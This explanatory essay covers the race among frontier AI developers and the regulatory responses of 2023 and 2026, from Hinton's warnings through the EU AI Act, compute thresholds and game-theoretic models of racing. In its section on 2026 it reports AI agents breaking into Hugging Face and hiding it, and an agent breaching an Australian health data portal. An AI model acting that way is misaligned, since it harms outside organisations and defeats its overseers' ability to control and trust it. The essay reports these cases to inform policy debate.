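# Government regulation and international coordination as responses to the race to build frontier AI

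## The race among AI developers and the call for governments to step in

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build them and compete for customers, staff, investors and computer chips. Their governments compete too, since each regards a lead in AI as a strategic advantage. People usually call this competition a race, meaning that each developer or state speeds up, or spends less on safety, for fear that a rival will get there first. Many AI researchers, and some of the companies' own executives, think the race leaves too little time to make the systems safe, and they doubt that any single company or country can slow down alone without losing ground. This is why some argue that governments have to step in, with laws that bind every developer in a country and agreements that bind the countries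 themselves.

### Basic terms

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Models with more training compute have generally been more capable, so access to advanced chips largely determines who can compete, and some laws use a training compute threshold to define which models they cover. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot then recall the model, whereas it can switch off one that runs only on its own servers.

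Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody writes out a model's behaviour line by line; it emerges from training, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, because people could not reliably check the work of such a system or overrule it. (The US government now also uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, a usage that VOA, the American state broadcaster, follows in its reporting.)

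Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the full form as a system designing and developing its successor with no human involvement. Weaker forms, in which AI tools make human researchers faster, already exist. Recursive self-improvement matters to the race because a developer whose models speed up its own research might outpace its competitors, and because people would have less time to examine each new model before the next one arrived.

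### Who is competing

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides China's developers into the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and a few start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese companies release their best models with open weights. This has made the models popular, including in the United States, but brings in little money. China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The United States also has roughly sixteen times China's AI computing power.

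The models are closer than one would expect from those figures. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of benchmark tests, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, scored 47. Index points are hard to convert into time, so analysts tend to measure the gap by how long ago American models reached the scores that Chinese models reach today. The research group Epoch AI estimates six to seven months.

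The US government wants to widen that gap, and the Chinese government wants to close it. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States is ahead but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. It is unclear how large a lead would let Washington relax. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big it would have to be, and says none of them had a clear answer.

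A race among AI developers can go badly even if none of them is reckless. Suppose that two developers each have a new model that would benefit from three more months of safety tests. If only one waits, it loses customers and perhaps staff, and the public is still exposed to the rival's less-tested model. Each therefore has a reason to release early whatever the other does, although both might prefer that both wait. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The textbook remedy is an outside authority that makes everyone wait. A national government can do this for companies in its own country, but no such authority exists over countries, so they would need an agreement.

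Some developers accept much of this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), grants that commercial competition drives a very real "race to the bottom". He thinks a careful company can counteract it by example. In his account, recruits who choose Anthropic for some safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. But the essay also proposes legislation, including limits on the pace of development, so he evidently does not expect good example to be enough.

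### Geoffrey Hinton's argument in 2023

The case for global regulation reached a wide public in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* broke the story, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* notes. Hinton, then 75, had worked on neural networks, the brain-inspired mathematical models behind today's AI, since the 1970s, when few of his colleagues believed in them. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for the company he had founded with two students, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Hinton had no complaint about the company's conduct but wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to think about his employer.

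Hinton had recently shortened his estimate of when machines might outsmart people from as much as fifty years to between five and twenty. He explains his reasons most fully in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). The chatbots of the day had about a trillion connections, compared with some 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held thousands of times more general knowledge than any person. Hinton attributed much of this to copying. Ten thousand copies of one model can each learn from different data, then share what they learn by copying their weights at trillions of bits a second, while people share knowledge in sentences at perhaps a few hundred bits a second.

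Hinton told the *Times*, and repeated in other interviews that month, that companies and countries were pushing one another forward and that the race would not stop without some kind of global regulation. He thought that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them, but he did not expect restraint by one side to help. BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* (2023) reports that he had not signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause because if people in America stopped, people in China would not. He also told PBS that the technology was too useful in medicine, materials science and weather forecasting for anyone to give it up.

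Hinton said global rules might be impossible because companies and countries could carry on in secret. "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it," he told CNN. A government has little reason to stop if it cannot tell whether its rival has stopped, and this problem has troubled advocates of regulation ever since.

His best hope was that leading scientists would work together on ways to control the technology. He told PBS that learning how to control it would take many small experiments during development, before the systems were out of control, and that mainly researchers at the companies could run them. He roughly estimated that 99 percent of the money went into making AI more capable and 1 percent into its dangers, and he wanted something closer to an even split. He also thought rival governments could cooperate on preventing a superintelligence from taking over, since none of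 them, Chinese, American or European, wants that to happen. He considered agreement on fake videos harder because some politicians stand to gain from them. He compared the shared interest in preventing a takeover to the one that led Cold War enemies to cooperate against nuclear war.

If Hinton is right about that shared interest, the race differs from the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody gains by being the first to reach a disaster, so each side would hold back if it were sure the other was doing so too. Neither side has that assurance, which is the main reason Hinton's doubt about detection weakens his own hope for an agreement. Advocates of a treaty have had to show that inspectors could find a hidden project, or at least one large enough to matter, while advocates of national law have had to show that one country can regulate its own companies without letting another take the lead. Opponents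 of both share Hinton's premises that rivals will not stop and that nobody can check, and conclude that restraint would mostly benefit the least careful competitor. Scientific cooperation would let researchers share a method of control without a treaty, but the method only helps if developers use it, and a company in a race will be tempted to skip one that takes extra time or reduces performance.

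In 2023 Hinton wanted governments to punish unlabelled fakes but expected the companies' researchers to do most of the work of keeping AI under control. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that by the autumn of 2026 he was asking for an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration, to which companies would have to prove that a model does more good than harm before they release it. Others reject the premise that machines would dominate people simply by being smarter. LeCun, Hinton's fellow laureate and then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that he completely disagreed with it.

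### What made the question urgent in 2026

On 29 November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), the government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's central judgement that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI called this judgement highly uncertain. It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. By then AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had broken into outside organisations' systems.

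The best outside evidence on AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Human researchers still directed the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Staff with access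 to the strongest internal model said that it made them about twelve times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the models improved only about twice as fast as before, which suggests that much of the productivity gain did not speed up model progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early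 warning threshold.

During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and tried to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These cases show that weak control at one developer can harm another firm or a foreign government, even when the AI is nothing like a superintelligence. Harm to outsiders is the usual economic reason for regulating an industry. AI's cyber skills are also improving quickly. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less. After the incidents, Amodei called for a slowdown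 across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

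## What governments did in 2023

Hinton's interviews fell in the middle of ten weeks in which researchers and company executives asked governments to act. Some wanted a halt to training, while others wanted licences or international inspectors. Governments began to respond in July, and by December they had produced several promises, declarations and orders, along with two sets of rules that still apply.

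### The demands of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter also called for new AI regulators, legal liability for harm, and official tracking of large pools of computing power. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, the textbook author Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) put the number at more than 30,000 a year later. No leading developer paused, and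 no government imposed a moratorium. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

On 16 May a subcommittee of the US Senate questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter. The US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the official transcript. Altman asked for a new agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto the internet, and independent auditors would check the results. He thought the much stronger systems he expected to follow would need this scheme, but the models of the day did not. Marcus proposed a safety review before any release to a mass public, like the Food and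 Drug Administration's review of medicines, and an agency that could recall a model afterwards.

Montgomery disagreed about what the law should cover. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and no rules for the technology itself. She thought existing regulators could do much of the regulating, and she worried that waiting for a new agency would delay action on present harms. Senator Mazie Hirono thought general-purpose models would be hard to sort by use, because the same model can write a joke or produce election disinformation. Senator Chris Coons added that the existing agencies lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. A law that covered only uses would leave developers in the race free to train models as large as they could afford.

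Six days after the hearing, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the licensing idea to the international level. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover every project above a set level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that major governments might merge the leading projects into one, or that developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year, an early form of what Amodei and others now call pacing. They wanted no licences or audits below the threshold, because they considered the risks of existing models comparable to those of other internet technologies. They did not favour stopping superintelligence altogether, because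 they thought this would require something like global surveillance and might still fail. They expected the authority to develop in stages, with companies voluntarily adopting some of its rules and individual countries then implementing them.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders had not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement showed ministers that the heads of the leading companies took the danger seriously, but it proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about a pause or licensing could all sign it.

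### July: promises in Washington, a debate in New York

On 21 July President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary commitments that were not legally binding. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do.

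The fact sheet makes the promise of testing look broader than it was. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text, in which the promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Every model already on the market was exempt, and a company that trailed the leaders could improve its models considerably before the promises applied to them. In September eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed a version that partly fixed this. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) gives the text of that version, which applies the promises to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model.

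The companies also did not say how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would see the final version, as *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out. In principle, a company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments. Both versions of the commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, but Congress passed no such law during Biden's term.

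Three days before the White House ceremony, the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI, chaired by the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) said that generative AI had shocked him even though he had followed the field for years. He called for a new UN body on AI, according to VOA's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two outside experts also briefed the Council. According to *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (Glenn, 2023), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, urged governments not to leave control of AI to private companies, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked for a long-term strategy to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

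The American executive and the Chinese scientist took the problem similarly seriously, but their governments emphasised different things. Arab News' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reports that China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting principles, while the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people. The Council adopted no resolution, and the meeting placed no duty on any country or company.

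### China's interim measures

By then China already had binding rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July, effective 15 August. The measures cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, label certain generated content and prevent output that the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the political system. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator. Authorities can order a provider to suspend its service.

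In practice this works much like a licence for public chatbots. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of August after receiving approval, and several other companies did the same. By the end of 2024 about 300 services had registered. But the measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could train a model of any size, test it internally or sell it abroad without being covered. The assessments also focused on what a chatbot might say, and much less on whether people could control a more capable successor.

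The final text was milder than the draft the regulator published in April. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which probably no developer of a large model could have done. The final version only requires them to take effective steps to improve the data, and it drops the draft's specific fines. The measures also state that China gives equal weight to development and security.

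### October: a UN panel, a G7 code and a US order

On 26 October, Guterres appointed a first version of his UN body, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It was to study how countries might govern AI together and make recommendations, but it had no authority over anyone. In its final report, in September 2024, it recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, both of which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. It also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that time.

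On 30 October the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began at its summit in Hiroshima in May. The code's eleven points largely resemble the White House commitments. Under the code, developers should assess risks before and after release, report what their models can do, share information about incidents and protect their model weights. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a system for companies to report how they follow the code. This makes companies easier to compare, but those that report nothing face no penalty.

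Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the same day. It was the first American measure to place a legal duty specifically on frontier developers. Congress had passed no AI law he could use, so he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than a stated amount of compute had to tell the Commerce Department. It also had to report who held the weights, how it protected them and how the model had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

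The order required companies to report, but they did not need permission to begin training or to release a model, and the order set no level of danger at which they had to stop. Commerce began collecting information under the order in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports that September. It had not completed the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Unlike a statute, an executive order can be cancelled by the next president without Congress.

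### Bletchley and the two institutes

Britain invited governments, companies and researchers to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration there, less than four months after the Security Council debate. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional, and that many of the risks are international and best addressed through cooperation. They also committed to building a shared scientific understanding of those risks and developing policies in their own countries.

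The declaration is a political statement without legal force. It sets no limit on training, creates no inspectorate and gives no deadline for passing laws. It leaves each country to choose its own approach and stresses the value of regulation that is proportionate and favours innovation. The follow-up was mostly further meetings, beginning in Seoul in May 2024, and a scientific report that Britain asked Bengio to lead.

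On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. This agreement was also voluntary. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which OpenAI prepared for the Paris summit of February 2025, still describes the company's promises at Bletchley and Seoul as voluntary commitments.

In autumn 2023, Britain turned a task force it had set up earlier in the year into the AI Safety Institute, which would test AI models and has since been renamed the AI Security Institute. The same week, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Neither institute was a regulator, so they could test an unreleased model only if its developer let them, and they could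 not delay its release if the results were bad. The Trump administration kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The two institutes were probably the most durable results of what Western governments did that autumn, because they gave governments staff who could examine a frontier model without relying entirely on the company that had built it.

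### The EU's agreement on the AI Act

The European Union had started earlier than the others. In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems mainly by use, the approach Montgomery recommended to the senators. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme well because people could use it for almost anything. According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, two European Parliament committees backed a draft of the law a week before Altman testified. That draft included duties for developers of general-purpose models.

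In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct that the companies would write. They feared the duties would hurt European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were trying to catch up with American ones. On 8 December, after about three days of talks, Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement that kept binding rules but limited the heaviest to the most powerful models. Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU would have to document it, publish a summary of its training data and respect copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights. Fines could reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

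The EU AI Act was not yet binding in 2023, because legislators had agreed on its content but still had to write out and adopt the final text. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. It was still the only measure of 2023 that would require frontier developers to reduce large-scale risks and penalize them if they did not.

### Compute thresholds

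Both the US order and the AI Act needed a way to decide which models were powerful enough to cover. The pause letter had used GPT-4 as its limit and the White House commitments had used the industry frontier, but neither explained how to compare a model still in training with a finished one. Altman told the senators that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of compute that goes into a model. He would have preferred to define dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, which he considered more accurate but harder. Compute has the advantage that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas it has to test a model to learn what the model can do.

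A simple approximation gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter to improve the model's next prediction takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

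At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, while the US order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. The model's developer would therefore have the full set of European duties but would not have had to report the model to the US government. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, also falls between the two thresholds. It has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

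Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold, but no model known in 2023 had reached the US threshold of 10²⁶, which was ten times higher. The US order thus applied to the next generation of models, much as the companies' own commitments did. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that type might help someone design a pathogen. Its threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the leading AI chip, at the precision common in training. Running at 40 percent of that capacity, such a cluster would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

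Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Altman warned that the threshold might have to fall as researchers found more efficient algorithms, since a later model can do as much with less training. Many newer models also use only part of their parameters for each token. For these models the formula should count only the active parameters, so a model with more parameters can have used less compute. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it calculate for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. European legislators made some allowance for these problems by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it, and by letting a developer argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. These provisions make the rule fairer, but they require regulators to judge capabilities, which a compute threshold lets them postpone.

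### How far governments moved

The measures differ most in whether anyone had to obey them and in how long they lasted.

| Measure (2023) | What it required, and of whom | Binding? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July | Safety tests, protection of weights and public reports, from seven companies and later others | No | Meant to last until regulation replaced them; Congress passed none under Biden |
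| UN Security Council meeting, July | Nothing | No | No resolution |
| China's interim measures, August | Content controls, security assessment and registration, from providers of public services | Yes | Still the basis for approving public chatbots |
| UN advisory body, October | Recommendations from its own 39 members | No | Led to a UN scientific panel and dialogue in 2025 |
| G7 code of conduct, October | Risk assessment, incident sharing and security, from developers of advanced AI | No | Voluntary reporting through the OECD since 2025 |
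| US Executive Order 14110, October | Reports on training, security and test results, from developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | Cooperation on risks, from 28 countries and the EU | No | Further summits and a scientific report |
| British and US institutes, November | Tests of models, with the developers' consent | No | Both continue under new names |
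| EU agreement on the AI Act, December | Risk reduction and incident reports, from developers of models with systemic risk | Not yet | Duties in force since August 2025 |

Nothing that governments adopted that year slowed frontier training. The two measures that immediately bound companies, China's and Biden's, left them free to train whatever they wanted. Governments fell far short of the demands made that spring. None imposed a pause or required a licence for training, and none proposed negotiations on international inspectors or a limit on yearly growth. The closest match was the US order's tracking of computing power, which the pause letter had asked for and Trump ended less than fifteen months later. OpenAI's staged plan fared somewhat better, since companies made voluntary promises and the EU agreed on a law, but there was no progress towards the international authority at the end of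 the plan.

Nine months after an open letter was too soon to expect a treaty. Governments had few people who understood the technology, so it made sense to start by hiring some. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued in October against rushing to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. At the Senate hearing, John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it in their enthusiasm to regulate. Richard Durbin said the Senate was designed to slow things down. Advocates of regulation had already conceded some of the case for waiting, since Altman and his colleagues did not want licences for the kind of models that existed in 2023.

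Knowing little about frontier AI was a good reason for governments to study it before fixing detailed rules, but a weaker reason to have no plan in case the results were bad. In 2023 they could have decided that a model which failed certain tests would be held back, and left the institutes to work out the tests. Sunak's government gave its institute the job of testing models but gave no minister the power to act on the results.

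Competition was the other reason, and it would have remained even if governments had known more. France, Germany and Italy wanted lighter rules so that their companies could catch up with American ones, and China softened its draft while its developers were also trying to catch up. In the United States, Altman asked the senators for a licensing requirement and told them in the same testimony that American leadership in AI was critical. Senator Lindsey Graham, who supported licensing, told him that the country would never quite get this right unless it did something about China. Altman replied that a world organisation might not be necessary, but that some controls would need to have global effect.

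## The case for binding national law

Companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises they made at the White House in 2023, and developers that followed the G7 code faced none for abandoning it. A binding rule, by contrast, is a legal duty backed by a penalty or by the power to block a model. The main argument for binding rules is that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, so even well-meaning executives find it too risky to keep a promise that rivals might break.

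### Why rushing pays

A numerical example shows more exactly when developers face a prisoner's dilemma and what would end it. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful (finish their safety work before release) or rush. The table gives each developer's score for every combination of choices, with A's score first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
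| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both rush and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Talking beforehand does not help, because even if A believes B's promise to be careful, A still gains a point by rushing.

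Now suppose a government takes 2 points from any developer that rushes. A lone rusher gets 2 instead of 4, and if both rush, each gets −1 instead of 1. A now does better by being careful, getting 3 rather than 2 if B is careful and 0 rather than −1 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both are careful and each gets 3 without being penalized. The law leaves both developers better off, so a company can sincerely ask for a rule that restricts it.

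In this example any penalty above 1 would deter rushing, since rushing never adds more than 1 point. But a developer will weigh the penalty by its chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch only half of those who rush, the penalty has to exceed 2. It also has to apply to both developers. If the law covers only A, A is careful and scores 0, while B rushes and scores 4. National law has this weakness when B is in another country, which is the main reason many advocates also want a treaty.

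In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that pausing training of its most capable models in September did real harm to its competitive position. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei, reports that he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies have an interest in describing their restraint as a sacrifice, but if the gaps are that small, six weeks is a large part of a lead.

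Amodei concludes that self-regulation is not enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him as saying in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. The likely difficulty is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so even developers that trusted one another completely might need a government's permission to slow down together.

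### When trust can replace a law

The argument depends heavily on the 4 points for rushing alone. Suppose that payoff were 2, with no penalty and the other payoffs unchanged. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing. If B rushes, A still does better by rushing, which gives 1 instead of 0. Each developer wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome is stable if both are careful or both rush. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

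What A does now depends on how likely it thinks B is to be careful. Call that probability p:

A's average score from being careful = 3p

A's average score from rushing = 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

A does better by being careful when p, its confidence that B will also be careful, is above one half. Anything that raises p above that level, such as a credible audit of B, can serve the same purpose as a law. Hinton's claim that nobody gains by being first to reach a disaster implies a game of this kind.

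Trust is harder to maintain among many developers. Suppose that a single developer that rushes leaves every careful one with nothing, and that each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of being careful. For a developer with four rivals, like each of the five main American companies, the chance that all of them are careful is about 66 percent, which is enough for it to be careful too. If China's six leading companies are also rivals, the chance drops to 35 percent, and the developer rushes. A law that makes the least trustworthy companies careful can therefore change the behaviour of the others too.

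Nobody has measured the real scores, so it is hard to know which game developers are playing. OpenAI says it wants a market in which many companies succeed, and in such a market the reward for being first would be modest. Recursive self-improvement would increase that reward by letting a company turn a short lead into a long one. As AI does more of the research, the original game, in which trust is not enough, becomes the more plausible description of the race.

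### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams to build the first transformative AI and found that knowing more about each other can make the teams less careful.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

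Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. With n teams, each settles on the same safety level, from which none can gain by moving alone:

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

In the model, teams choose less safety when there are more of them or when the enmity between them is greater. They choose more when the maximum capability is higher, because skill then varies more widely and a team is less likely to win by skimping on safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, both teams choose full safety, so the risk of disaster is zero. With four teams under the same conditions, the safety level drops to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50 percent. Halving the enmity between the four teams brings the risk back to zero.

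If there are again two teams, but each now knows its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, because a weak team knows it can hardly win any other way. The average risk rises from zero to 33 percent. If each team also knows the other's capability, the risk rises to about 42 percent. The stronger team then chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because its rival would give up all safety to overtake it. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

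This result is weaker than it sounds, because teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, while real developers test their systems and know roughly how good they are. For such developers, also knowing their rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk in the model. When enmity between teams is low, making all capabilities public can reduce it.

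In the model, there is also one race with one winner, each team sets its safety level once, and more safety always means less speed. There are no courts, regulators, or customers who avoid unsafe products. Most importantly, the teams learn how capable their rivals are but never how careful. A developer in the assurance game needs to know whether its rival is careful. An inspector could increase trust by reporting on a company's safety work without revealing how good its models are, so that a rival wouldn't learn how close the race is.

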